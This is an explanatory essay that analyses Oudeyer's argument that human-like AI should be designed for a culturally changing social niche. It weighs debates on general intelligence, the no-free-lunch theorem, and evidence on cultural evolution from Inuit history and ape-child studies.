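# Why ecological niche and socio-cultural environment should shape the design of human-like artificial intelligence

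## What does the argument from the ecological niche say?

An ecological niche is the surroundings a species lives in, together with the problems it repeatedly has to solve there. The argument from the ecological niche applies this idea to artificial intelligence (AI). Its premises are that animals' minds suit the places where they evolved, and that the human niche is a social world that culture keeps changing. The conclusion is that anyone who wants a machine with human-like intelligence should build it for such a world and test it there.

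Pierre-Yves Oudeyer made this case in an interview with Manfred Eppe, published as Eppe and Oudeyer's *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche* (2021) in the German journal *KI – Künstliche Intelligenz*. Oudeyer heads the Flowers lab at Inria, the French national research institute for computer science, and has worked since the early 2000s on robots that learn out of curiosity. Eppe was a senior researcher at Universität Hamburg studying how robots form abstract concepts. The interview was part of a special issue on developmental robotics. Researchers in this field build robots that keep learning over long periods, somewhat as infants do, whereas conventional engineers design a procedure for one task. This background helps explain Oudeyer's conclusion, since he recommends his own line of work as the remedy.

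Oudeyer accurately calls the piece "a perspective" in the abstract, as it reports no new experiment. He describes earlier experiments from his lab, but they concern curiosity and bear only on the last step of the argument. For his claims about how mind and culture evolved together, he cites four works by other people without discussing them. Support for most of the steps has to come from outside the paper.

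### The basic terms

Biologists use "niche" in more than one sense. Joseph Grinnell, who built a research programme on the word in 1917, meant an animal's habitat and the habits that let it live there. Ten years later, Charles Elton meant an animal's place among other living things, especially its food and enemies. Elton's sense can also include animals that alter their surroundings, such as beavers that dam rivers. Oudeyer's use is closer to Elton's, because he treats people as the main feature of the human niche and as the ones who keep changing it. *Evolving Belief, Evolving Minds* also includes social factors in its definition of a niche, alongside space, climate and nutrients. It lists several patterns that emerged with the human niche over the past two million years, including a much longer childhood, unusually close cooperation and eventually language.

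Researchers who study cultural evolution define culture as whatever people learn from one another, such as skills, beliefs, norms and languages. Cultural evolution is change over time in what a population knows and does. Mesoudi (2024), in *Cultural Evolution*, compares it with genetic inheritance and notes that a child gets genes from two parents but can pick up ideas from teachers, friends, books or the internet. Culture is cumulative when improvements build on one another, and it can then change quickly. The first Moon landing came 66 years after the Wright brothers' first flight. Oudeyer defines cultural evolution as the capability of human societies to invent things, share them and pass them on to later generations, so he mostly means cumulative culture. The distinction matters because many animals learn traditions from one another, but only humans unambiguously have cumulative culture.

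The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) takes its definitions of learning from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. He defines social learning as any learning that other people influence, and individual learning as learning by observing the environment or acting on it directly. Henrich accepts that the two overlap. Other people's past actions influence almost everything a human learns. For example, a child alone with a box of wooden blocks learns by herself, but other people chose the shapes of the blocks and built the room.

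In reinforcement learning, an agent, which may be a program or a robot, acts, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to get more of them. The usual aim is to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later and so on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. In the simplest version, the agent keeps an estimate V of the reward to expect. After each outcome r, it changes V by α(r − V), a fraction α of the difference between the actual and expected reward. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the same algorithm in the same environment will produce extremely different behaviour if the designer defines the states, actions or rewards differently. Whoever designs the agent's world therefore decides much of what it can learn, and Oudeyer's criticism of AI research is largely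 about those worlds.

A language model is a neural network, a program with many adjustable connection strengths, that first learns to predict text. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, from Georgetown University's CSET, gives the example of "Mary had a little", which a model will very likely continue with "lamb". A good prediction need not be a helpful or accurate answer, as IEEE's *Large language models* explains, so developers train the network further on examples of well-followed instructions and by reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier improvements came mostly from larger models and more data, while recent ones come increasingly from this later training and from extra computation at the time of use. People wrote most of the text that these models first learn from, so on Henrich's broad definition a language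 model is already learning from others, though not in the way a child does.

### The six premises

Oudeyer did not number his steps. Set out in order, they are these:

1. Each kind of intelligence suits a particular ecological niche, so no single scale can rank them all.
2. What distinguishes the human niche is social interaction that cultural evolution keeps changing.
3. Human cognition has adapted to keep up with that change, and by inventing cognitive tools people cause more of it.
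4. Any machine that is to be intelligent in the human world must cope with an environment of this kind.
5. AI research has lacked this view, both in its theory and in its experiments.
6. The remedy is developmental AI, which models how children acquire skills through curiosity, a body and social interaction.

To support premise 1, Oudeyer compares ants, dogs, birds and humans, each of which solves problems that the others do not have. Some ants live in extreme climates and chemical conditions that people handle badly, so humans would rank near the bottom on a test based on ants' problems. A test based on the problems of animals that live where sight is useless would rank everyone by sense of smell. Oudeyer concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that is good at everything, does not exist, and that "human-like intelligence" is a better name for what people usually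 want. Whether human intelligence is itself general is disputed.

The comparison with ants shows that a ranking depends on the choice of problems. It does not show that two minds facing the same problems cannot be compared, and the rest of the argument depends on such comparisons, since premise 4 sets a standard that machines in the human world can meet or miss. Oudeyer returns to ants in *AI Acculturation for All* (2026), where he writes that judging today's AI systems by measures made for humans is like giving ants a language test. This is slightly at odds with the interview, where he asked for better ways to evaluate machines against human-like intelligence. The two are consistent if the interview is about machines that researchers intend to be human-like and the later essay is about systems he considers a new type of object.

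Premise 2 returns to the example of ants. Ants also have a rich social life, so social life alone cannot set the human niche apart. Oudeyer says the difference is that the social world of ants is not constantly changing, because ants have no cultural evolution. His human example is children, who must keep learning the rules of new social games. Suppose a girl knows every game in her playground, then moves to a school where the children have made up their own rules. Her knowledge is of limited use there, and she needs to be able to work out the new rules from other people.

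Premise 3 adds a feedback loop. People invent physical tools, such as rakes and knives, and cognitive tools, which are learned and extend what a mind can do. Oudeyer's examples of cognitive tools are natural language and mathematics. Cognitive tools make further inventions easier, and those inventions change the world that the next generation grows up in and has to adapt to. Oudeyer places this loop at the core of an "open-ended growth of complexity".

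That premise combines two claims that need different evidence. The first, that inventions change the world children are born into, is easy to observe. The second, that the human mind is an adaptation to such change, is about the distant past and is harder to establish. Mesoudi describes an open debate over whether imitation, language and the ability to understand other minds are products of genetic evolution or of culture. The second claim is ambiguous because Oudeyer's wording is compatible with either answer.

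He supports premise 5 by saying that very few benchmarks in deep reinforcement learning, the branch that uses neural networks, involve complex problems of social interaction, but he gives no count. He is more cautious about premise 6 than the numbered list suggests, since the abstract calls developmental AI a "promising approach". In the abstract of a talk on Carmin.tv, a French archive of recorded lectures, he describes the programme in terms of a child that sets its own goals, turns language and culture into cognitive tools, and learns through a body. But he told Eppe that embodiment is central for some organisms in some environments and perhaps less so for others.

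### Origin, requirement and method

The list mixes different kinds of claims, and the interview moves quickly between them. Premises 1 to 3 are about how human minds came to be the way they are. Premise 4 is about what human-like AI must be able to do, premise 5 is a judgment about a research field, and premise 6 is a recommendation for how to build human-like AI. Good evidence about human evolution is not good evidence for a way of building machines, though it is easy to mistake one for the other.

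Even if a changing culture shaped the human mind, as Oudeyer believes, nothing follows for a program that forecasts the weather. To support the requirement, the argument must also assume that the machine will work among people, and that life among people still poses the kind of problem that shaped their ancestors. Both assumptions look reasonable for an assistant or a household robot. Less obviously, the argument must assume that nobody else will adapt the machine. A system that learned nothing after its release might still keep up with new slang and new rules if its makers retrained it often enough. Oudeyer says only that the machine must be able to "deal with" its environment, which leaves open whether the machine or its makers do the learning.

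The requirement also doesn't depend on the account of human origins. *Grounding Artificial Intelligence in the Origins of Human Behavior* (Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2020) describes other hypotheses from anthropology about what drove human evolution. These start with an unstable climate in East Africa, where food and predators varied unpredictably, and treat culture as one of the later consequences. Even if one of them fully explained human evolution, an office assistant would still have to cope with reorganisations, new managers and changing norms about which jokes are acceptable. Premise 4 depends on what the human world is like now, so someone who doubts premise 3 can still accept it.

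It is harder to justify the step from the requirement, living in a changing culture, to the method, development. *Developmental Robotics*, a chapter on the field, assumes that because evolution selected development as the process that produces some of the highest known forms of intelligence, development is plausibly crucial for producing such intelligence in machines. The claim about evolution is hard to deny, but the conclusion about machines does not follow from it, because the success of one method tells us little about others. Evolution also worked under limits that engineers do not share. Engineers can copy a trained network as easily as any other file, but no animal can copy what an adult has learned directly into a newborn's brain. Some features of human childhood may have evolved because of that limit and have little to do with living in a changing culture.

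Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, who work in Oudeyer's lab, concede that there are many paths to machines with an open-ended range of skills and that human ecology seems to be only one of them. Their reasons for choosing it anyway are mostly practical. Nobody has the computing power to try every possible environment. Researchers can judge behaviour more easily in a familiar one, where they can borrow measures such as equality or sustainability. And human evolution is the one known case in which the process worked. These are good reasons to try the human route, but they don't show that a builder has to take it. Another group working on developmental AI, at the Frankfurt Institute for Advanced Studies (FIAS), believes that imitating human cognitive development is the most promising route to more human-like AGI, something Oudeyer says does not exist.

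When the aim is to understand humans, the method follows almost directly from the origin. Oudeyer told Eppe that he sees AI as a tool for understanding the human species, and much of his lab's work models how infants learn. A model meant to explain how children come to speak has to go through something like a childhood, because a system that acquired the same skill by another route would explain little about children, however well it spoke. For an engineer, however, whether development works better than the alternatives is an open, empirical question. A machine that coped with a changing social world without any childhood would show that development is unnecessary, but it would not contradict premises 1 to 4.

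## Is human intelligence general?

Premise 1, that each kind of intelligence suits a particular niche, is harder to accept for people than for ants. Humans live in deserts and on polar coasts, and some learn organic chemistry, which none of their distant ancestors needed. If human intelligence works almost anywhere, perhaps a machine's could too, and such a machine might function in the human world without being designed for it. Researchers who doubt that intelligence can be so general often appeal to a theorem about learning.

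### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert published the "no free lunch" theorem for learning from examples in 1996. Roughly, it states that any two learning methods perform equally well on average over all possible problems. A small case shows why this is true.

Suppose a forager comes to a valley with three kinds of berry, each either edible or poisonous. She learns which the first two are and has to guess the third. There are eight possible valleys, one for each combination of edible and poisonous berries. In mathematical terms, each valley is a yes/no function on three inputs. The table compares two rules she could follow.

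| Berry 1 | Berry 2 | Berry 3 | Guess "same as berry 2" | Guess "opposite of berry 2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| edible | edible | edible | right | wrong |
| edible | edible | poisonous | wrong | right |
| edible | poisonous | edible | wrong | right |
| edible | poisonous | poisonous | right | wrong |
| poisonous | edible | edible | right | wrong |
| poisonous | edible | poisonous | wrong | right |
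| poisonous | poisonous | edible | wrong | right |
| poisonous | poisonous | poisonous | right | wrong |

Each rule is right in four of the eight valleys, and no other rule would do better. Whatever the forager learns about the first two berries, exactly two valleys fit what she has learned, and they differ on the third berry, so any guess is right in only one of them. If all eight valleys are equally likely, her guess is no more accurate than a coin toss.

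Now suppose she lives in a region with only two kinds of valley, one where every berry is edible and one where every berry is poisonous. "Same as berry 2" is now always right, while "opposite of berry 2" is always wrong and would make her refuse good food in one valley and eat poison in the other. In a region where edible and poisonous berries always alternate, the results are reversed. Which rule is better depends on the region, as we would expect from premise 1.

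The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that all the valleys are equally likely. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) identifies this assumption as the problem with using the theorem to argue against general-purpose learning, since under it the examples a learner has seen are no evidence about the ones it hasn't. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) makes a similar point with the 2^128 yes/no functions of seven binary inputs. A learner that prefers simple functions gains nothing on average over the whole set, but it can still do much better than chance if there is reason to expect the true function to be simpler than the most complex ones.

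Real-world problems seem to share structure. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a great deal of it, that neural networks are biased towards the same kind of structure, and that the no free lunch theorem may therefore not restrict machine learning in practice. A learner still has to assume something about its world to do better than chance, but the theorem doesn't specify how narrow that assumption has to be. For example, a mind that assumed simple patterns tend to continue could do well in a very wide range of places.

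### Two definitions of intelligence

Premise 1 also includes the claim that no single scale can rank all kinds of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed exactly such a scale. Informally, they define an agent's intelligence as how well it can reach its goals across a wide range of environments. The formal version is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E.

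- π is the agent, which chooses each action in the light of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all computable environments, meaning those that a computer program could simulate, with total reward capped at 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ.
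- Υ(π) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but that answer would be wrong on an intelligence test.

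By this measure Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, has very low intelligence. It earns a high reward in one fairly complex environment and almost nothing elsewhere. A crude program that tabulates which actions have earned rewards would score higher. Critics had objected that the no-free-lunch theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter replied that the theorem doesn't apply because their measure doesn't weight all environments equally.

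That reply is correct, but the weights weaken the scale as an answer to Oudeyer. Legg and Hutter note that culture is part of an agent's environment, so the sum includes the human niche. But describing a playground full of children would take an enormous program, so skill there would by itself add almost nothing to the score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for Legg and Hutter's weights. The scale is also hard to use, since no program can compute K exactly. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn it into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. A single scale is therefore possible in theory, but choosing one means deciding which environments matter most.

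In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) thinks that decision is unavoidable and should be explicit. He defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a stated scope of tasks, allowing for its initial knowledge, its amount of practice and how far the tasks differ from that practice. If two systems begin with similar knowledge and practise equally long on tasks that neither could prepare for, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Skill alone is not a sufficient measure, because a developer can produce it by training a system on more data. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

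Chollet argues that human intelligence, like human physical fitness, is general only in a limited sense. Human bodies evolved for something like running on the savanna. They can also swim across lakes and climb Everest, but they could not survive for long on Venus. Human minds have similar limits. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. They can pack shapes together in two dimensions, are worse at it in three and cannot manage it in four. These examples are better evidence of specialisation than the theorem, because they compare human performance on closely related real problems.

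Chollet's conclusion is close to Oudeyer's. He rejects Legg and Hutter's absolute scale and recommends that researchers work specifically on human-like intelligence and measure it against people, because human tasks are the only ones anyone can yet assess properly. But he and Oudeyer would build very different tests. Chollet wants tasks that require only the knowledge he considers innate, about objects, agents, small numbers and geometry. He excludes language and everything else that people learn, which includes most of what Oudeyer considers distinctive about the human niche.

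His ARC-AGI benchmarks apply the definition using abstract puzzles that people find easy and that are meant to be unsolvable by memorisation or brute-force search. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition tied so closely to one class of puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles.

### LeCun against Hassabis

In December 2025, two of the best-known people in AI argued publicly about whether human intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that people think of themselves as general, but "it's simply an illusion". He had said much the same in an earlier talk in Paris, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribed. He said there that Meta preferred the name "advanced machine intelligence" because human intelligence is "actually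 quite specialized".

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, 2025). Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns. But he argued that a general system can in principle learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data, and that human brains are approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any procedure someone can spell out in exact steps.

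LeCun answered more fully in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, written with three co-authors (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They deny that they have confused anything and argue that humans are neither universal (able to act intelligently in every computable environment) nor general in Hassabis's sense (able to adapt to any computable task). Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, they write, its memory, time and attention are finite, so it can deal with only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They argue that people feel general because they can't see their own blind spots.

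Hassabis's standard is too easy to meet. Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?* that if general intelligence meant being able to compute anything computable, within the limits of one's resources, a laptop would have it. Replacing computing with learning doesn't help much, because a laptop can also run a program that tries possible answers until one works. Legg and Hutter had already observed that, for this reason, solving a problem in the very long run may take little intelligence.

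But the standard that Goldfeder and colleagues use is impossible to meet. A yes/no function of 300 binary inputs has 2^300 cases, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Almost all such functions have no description much shorter than the full list of cases, so no physical machine could store them. Humans can represent only a tiny fraction of these functions, but the same is true of ants and data centres, and nobody has a use for the rest. The disagreement that matters is about how well people learn the tasks that actually come up, with the time and memory they have.

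### What chess shows

Both sides use chess as evidence. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player ever, is good only by human standards, since ordinary computers now play far better and a program that beats him is not especially hard to write. LeCun said on the podcast that people play worse than computers because they lack the memory and speed to search through enough possible moves.

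Losing to chess programs shows that human ability at chess has a ceiling, but it doesn't show that human ability is narrow. Goldfeder and colleagues argue in the same paper that a specialist will normally beat a generalist at the specialist's own task, so by their reasoning a generalist should lose to a chess program. A better test is to change the task. Legg and Hutter remarked that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

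Hassabis found it amazing that humans could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. These inventions show that human abilities reach well beyond the problems that shaped them. They are weaker evidence that human intelligence has no blind spots, because people invent games that they are able to play. Chess has a flat board and pieces that stay where the players put them. A four-dimensional version would be easy to define but hard for people to play.

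No one person designed the 747 from nothing, and chess took its present form over centuries. Chollet allows that people become more general when they pool their efforts over time or use outside aids, though he considers the gain incremental and well short of universality. Almost nobody can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head, but many schoolchildren could do it with pencil, paper and the method they learned in class. People also wrote the chess programs that beat Carlsen. Some of what looks like the generality of the human brain therefore comes from the brain together with its cognitive tools. This fits Oudeyer's account better than LeCun's or Hassabis's, which mostly discuss the brain by itself.

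Dietrich and colleagues doubt human generality for a different reason. They describe an ideal general intelligence as one that could solve any problem it recognises as a problem, within the limits of resources and computability. Humans recognise war and environmental damage as problems but have not solved them after generations of trying. This failure may be due more to conflicting interests than to limited intelligence, although Dietrich and colleagues would reply that motives are part of human intelligence.

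### How much specialisation the argument needs

Oudeyer's argument requires only that success depends on how well a mind fits its surroundings, and that a machine can do very well elsewhere and still lack abilities needed in the human world. Deep Blue is enough to establish this, since it beat the world chess champion but could not have played tag. Human intelligence doesn't have to be narrow, or as specialised as LeCun claims, for the argument to work.

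Oudeyer also states that AGI does not exist, which is true if "general" means good at everything. Few people use the word that strictly; a general practitioner, for example, is not expected to perform every operation. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises the opposing view that humans are "paradigm examples of general intelligence", whereas a pocket calculator has none despite its superhuman arithmetic. Goldfeder and colleagues call Chollet's phrase about limited generality a contradiction in terms, but this is true only if "general" is read strictly. Humans can be general in the ordinary sense and still have minds that suit some environments better than others.

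A more serious difficulty for the niche argument is that a learner can acquire its specialisation. Suppose the forager starts with no opinion about berries and visits a hundred valleys in the region where all the berries in a valley are alike. She will soon learn the right rule. She needs some assumptions to do this, such as that the next valley will resemble the previous ones, but they can be very broad. A machine with equally broad assumptions might learn to fit the human world from enough experience of it or data about it. Premise 1 gives a much stronger reason to expose such a machine to the human world than to design it specially for that world or raise it as people raise children.

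Oudeyer and LeCun agree that human intelligence is specialised but draw opposite conclusions about what researchers should aim for. Oudeyer takes human-like intelligence as the target. Goldfeder and colleagues reject it as too limited and propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to surpass people at anything people can do and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast a system learns new skills, rather than against human performance. Their slogan is that the AI that folds proteins should not also fold the laundry, and their example is AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

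However, defining "useful" brings human concerns back in. Goldfeder and colleagues leave the definition open, mention economic value and social agreement as possibilities, and say that the choice hardly affects their argument. It does affect what people would build or measure, because either definition would make the list of tasks depend on human institutions, which change. A system that predicts how proteins fold might work well for decades despite such changes, but one that advises people on what to wear to a funeral would need to keep up with them.

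Dietrich and colleagues also oppose copying human intelligence, partly because a machine with a human-like psychology might suffer. They want AI that complements people by being good at what people do badly. But they conclude that it would have to be a team player, able to work out what its human colleagues know and want and to ask the right one for help. This covers much of Oudeyer's premise 4, even though they don't want AI to be human-like in most other ways.

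## Did a changing culture shape the human mind?

A mind can come to fit its surroundings through learning, evolution, or both. According to premises 2 and 3, the human niche is a social world that culture keeps changing, and human minds adapted to the change. These are partly claims about evolution. Researchers can't rerun human evolution without culture, so they compare people with other animals and look at what happened to groups that lacked the knowledge they needed.

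### Four explanations of human success

Between 50,000 and 60,000 years ago, people spread out of Africa. By 5,000 years ago they lived in almost every habitat on land except Antarctica and some Pacific islands, a wider range than any other land vertebrate has.

John Tooby, Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker give most of the credit to individual reasoning. They argue that people evolved to fill a "cognitive niche". Other animals rely on mental mechanisms that suit particular problems, but people can work out causes and effects, and so can improvise a trap or a poison in a place their ancestors never saw. Language and imitation then spread the results with little effort. If they are right, at least some people in each community should understand why its tools work, and clever adults in an unfamiliar place should have a good chance of working out how to live there.

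Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, argue that nobody is clever enough to work out alone all the methods people depend on. They think people succeed by copying others, often without understanding why a method works, while small improvements build up over generations. They would expect people to copy steps that look pointless, use tools they couldn't reinvent, and struggle once they lose contact with those who know the methods.

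Anthropologist Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis predicts that primates in larger groups will have larger brains for their size, because keeping track of allies and rivals is difficult. On the whole, they do. But Hahn, Sergiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *The coevolution of cognition and sociality* that group life can reduce the need for cognition as well as increase it. A monkey whose companions watch for leopards, for instance, can spend less time watching for them itself.

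Richard Potts, a palaeoanthropologist at the Smithsonian Institution, proposed that an increasingly unstable climate favoured versatile animals over those suited to a single habitat. If he is right, larger brains and new tools should appear when the climate varies most, and other animals should show some of the same trend. In *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, Richerson and Boyd (2020) note that brains grew in many mammal lineages, apparently as environments became more variable, but concede that the fossil record is too poor to establish the order of events in human evolution.

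Some of these accounts are compatible. Richerson and Boyd think the unstable climate favoured culture, because traditions can adapt to new conditions much faster than genes. They also think it is misguided to ask whether large brains are for social life or for getting food, since people get food by social means. The sharper disagreement is between accounts that emphasise individual reasoning and those that emphasise accumulated culture, and there are some rough historical tests of it.

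### Explorers and lost tools

In 1845 Sir John Franklin left Britain to look for the Northwest Passage with two ships, a large library and food for three years. The ships got stuck in the ice at King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. When food ran short, the crew set out on foot, and all of them died of starvation and scurvy, which lead from their tinned food may have made worse. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived in the area for almost a thousand years, and their name for the island's main harbour means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903. He asked the Netsilik to teach him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and he and his crew then completed the first voyage through the passage.

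Inuit hunters had a lot to learn. To catch a seal in winter, a hunter had to find one of its breathing holes, smell it to check that it was still in use, and feel its shape with a curved piece of antler. He then covered most of the hole with snow, laid a bit of down over the rest and stood still in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. Bows were also hard to make, because the only materials were driftwood, horn and antler. The Inuit made short bows and lashed a web of sinew to the backs for strength, probably because they had no glue that would hold in the cold and damp.

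Boyd and colleagues treat Franklin's voyage as a natural experiment: men with the same natural intelligence as the Inuit had two years to work out how to live in the Arctic, and failed. But the comparison is imperfect because Franklin's expedition had 129 men to feed, while Amundsen had six companions and the Netsilik lived in small groups. Even expert hunters might not have found enough seals for 129 people in one place. The case is good evidence that intelligence doesn't reliably save people in an emergency, but weaker evidence about what they could invent with more time and less hunger.

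The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a better case, because they already knew how to live in the Arctic. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed many of their older and more knowledgeable members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. Explorers who wintered with them in 1853 and 1861 reported that they had no kayaks, bows or leisters (three-pronged fishing spears). Without these tools, they couldn't hunt caribou and caught few of the char that filled the local streams. They remembered all three tools but couldn't make them. In about 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and reintroduced the tools, and the Polar Inuit adopted them at once. Their population, which had been falling, then began to grow.

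The design of their boats also suggests that they learned from the visitors rather than reinventing the kayak. Decades later, their kayaks still resembled the broad ones of Baffin Island, not the sleek West Greenland type. So for about 40 years, capable people who urgently needed a few tools had failed to recreate them from memory. Reasoning may still have played a part when people first invented those tools.

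Boyd and colleagues also cite Tasmania, where the toolkit gradually became simpler after rising seas cut the island off from Australia. Henrich had argued in 2004 that the population was too small to maintain difficult skills, because with fewer learners there is less chance that anyone will match the best toolmaker. Other anthropologists, including Dwight Read, countered that a simple toolkit may have been adequate for the way Tasmanians lived. The case is harder to judge than Greenland's because archaeologists have to infer from what survives which tools Tasmanians stopped making and why, whereas visitors to the Polar Inuit recorded both the absence of the tools and the effects of their return.

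### Copying without understanding

The cognitive and cultural accounts also differ over how well people understand their own practices. In some Fijian communities, pregnant and breastfeeding women don't eat certain sea animals that contain toxins, and these taboos reduce fish poisoning. The women all observe the same taboos but give different reasons for them. They seem to learn the taboos from prestigious women rather than work them out themselves. Richerson and Boyd also use the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide, which cooks make edible by leaching and toasting it. Amounts of cyanide too small to taste can do serious harm over the years, so a cook who skipped a step to save time might notice nothing wrong.

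In other cases, people understood a good deal. In the 1820s, hunters in West Greenland found that a kayak veered off course while they picked up and aimed a gun. One of them, Jens Reimer, tried trailing a line behind the boat, then fixed a wooden plate to the stern, like a European rudder. The plate didn't work very well, but younger hunters copied it. They were embarrassed by their crude versions and hid them below the waterline, where the plates turned out to keep the kayak steady enough for shooting. Boyd and colleagues use this as an example of copying and lucky accident, but Reimer had also identified the problem and was testing solutions to it.

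Psychologists have studied the same tendency by having an adult include useless steps when opening a puzzle box. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten used two boxes, one opaque and one clear. The demonstrator poked a stick into a hole in the top, to no effect, then used it to get food out through another hole. Young chimpanzees copied the useless poke when they couldn't see inside the box, but tended to skip it when the box was clear. Three- and four-year-old children copied it with both boxes. Psychologists call this over-imitation, and Boyd and colleagues report that children do it in small-scale societies as well as Western ones.

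The chimpanzees were more efficient, but the children's policy makes sense in a world full of practices like manioc cooking, where a learner can't tell which steps matter. A child might also copy the poke because she thinks it's a rule of the game or wants to please the adult. Tomasello (2018), whose group ran many of the early comparisons, once concluded that chimpanzees copy the result of an action while children copy the action itself. Later research by his own team and by Whiten led him to soften this contrast.

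### Comparing toddlers with apes

If people evolved mainly to be smarter, young children should do better than apes at every kind of problem. If they evolved mainly to learn from others, children should first pull ahead on social problems. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested these predictions by giving apes and young children 16 tasks, some physical and some social. The physical tasks were about space, quantities and causes, such as keeping track of a reward as the experimenter moved it. The social tasks were about learning from a demonstration, communicating, and working out what someone was looking at or trying to do. The apes lived in sanctuaries in Africa and Indonesia, and the children lived in a German city.

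| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 105 | 106 | 32 |
| Age in years | 2.5 | 3 to 21 | 3 to 10 |
| Correct on physical tasks | about 68% | about 68% | about 59% |
| Correct on social tasks | about 74% | 33–36% | 33–36% |

Chimpanzees and children tied on the physical tasks only on average. Chimpanzees were better at adding quantities and at using a stick to reach a reward, while children were better at using a noise or a shape to work out where the reward was. The children did better on five of the six social tasks. In one of these, an experimenter showed how to get a treat out of a plastic tube. The children followed her example, while the apes tried to bite the tube or break it open.

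Frans de Waal, a primatologist at Emory University, objected that the children, unlike the apes, were tested by members of their own species. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘Cultural intelligence’ gives toddlers advantage over chimps*, he suggested that this might not matter for tasks about objects but could matter for tasks about interaction with the experimenter. He returned to the matter in *Comparing social skills of children and apes* (de Waal, Boesch and colleagues, 2008), a letter about the study in *Science*. His objection is strong because a human tester might put the chimpanzees at a disadvantage only on the social tasks, where they fell behind the children. General discomfort with being tested should have lowered their physical scores too.

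Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) make a longer list of criticisms of this study and eight similar ones in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*. The researchers tested apes in cages and children outside them. They recruited most of the children through advertisements but took whichever captive apes were available. Most of the studies compared young children with much older apes. Unlike most of the apes, the children had also spent their lives among people who point at things. An earlier experiment on pointing included two apes raised in human surroundings, and Leavens found that those two did about as well as the children. *Assessing the Validity of Ape-Human Comparisons* (2008) defends the method, arguing that such comparisons can be valid if researchers take enough care.

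Later researchers gave versions of the same tests to other animals. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, tested 13 macaques and 5 baboons and found that they did about as well as the apes on most scales. The macaques beat both ape species on the "theory of mind" scale. That scale partly measures whether an animal looks where a person is looking, which could be a reflex, so the result probably doesn't mean that macaques are better at reading minds. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* reports that parrots matched chimpanzees on the social tasks but often did no better than chance. These results confirm that many animals do poorly when a human sets them social problems, but they don't resolve de Waal's objection, because the testers were still human.

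David Premack, a psychologist who had worked with chimpanzees for decades, thought the study tested for the wrong difference. He told Scientific American, in *Human Toddlers Trump Apes on Social Skills*, that an animal's ability is always narrow and tied to one goal, while human abilities are broad. His view is closer to the cognitive niche hypothesis. The toddlers' scores are compatible with his view, because a test of separate skills doesn't measure how widely anyone can apply them.

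### Animal traditions that build up

Oudeyer contrasted people with ants, which have no cultural evolution. Some other animals do have it. Humpback whale songs, for example, spread between groups and become more complex over time (Arizona State University, *What makes human culture unique?*, 2024). *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* (Kalan and Tennie, 2026) reports that researchers now largely accept that all great apes have culture. Researchers still disagree about how apes acquire it. According to one hypothesis, the "zone of latent solutions", an ape acquires only techniques that it could have invented alone, and watching others merely draws its attention to the right place or object. If so, ape traditions could never become more complex than what a single ape could invent.

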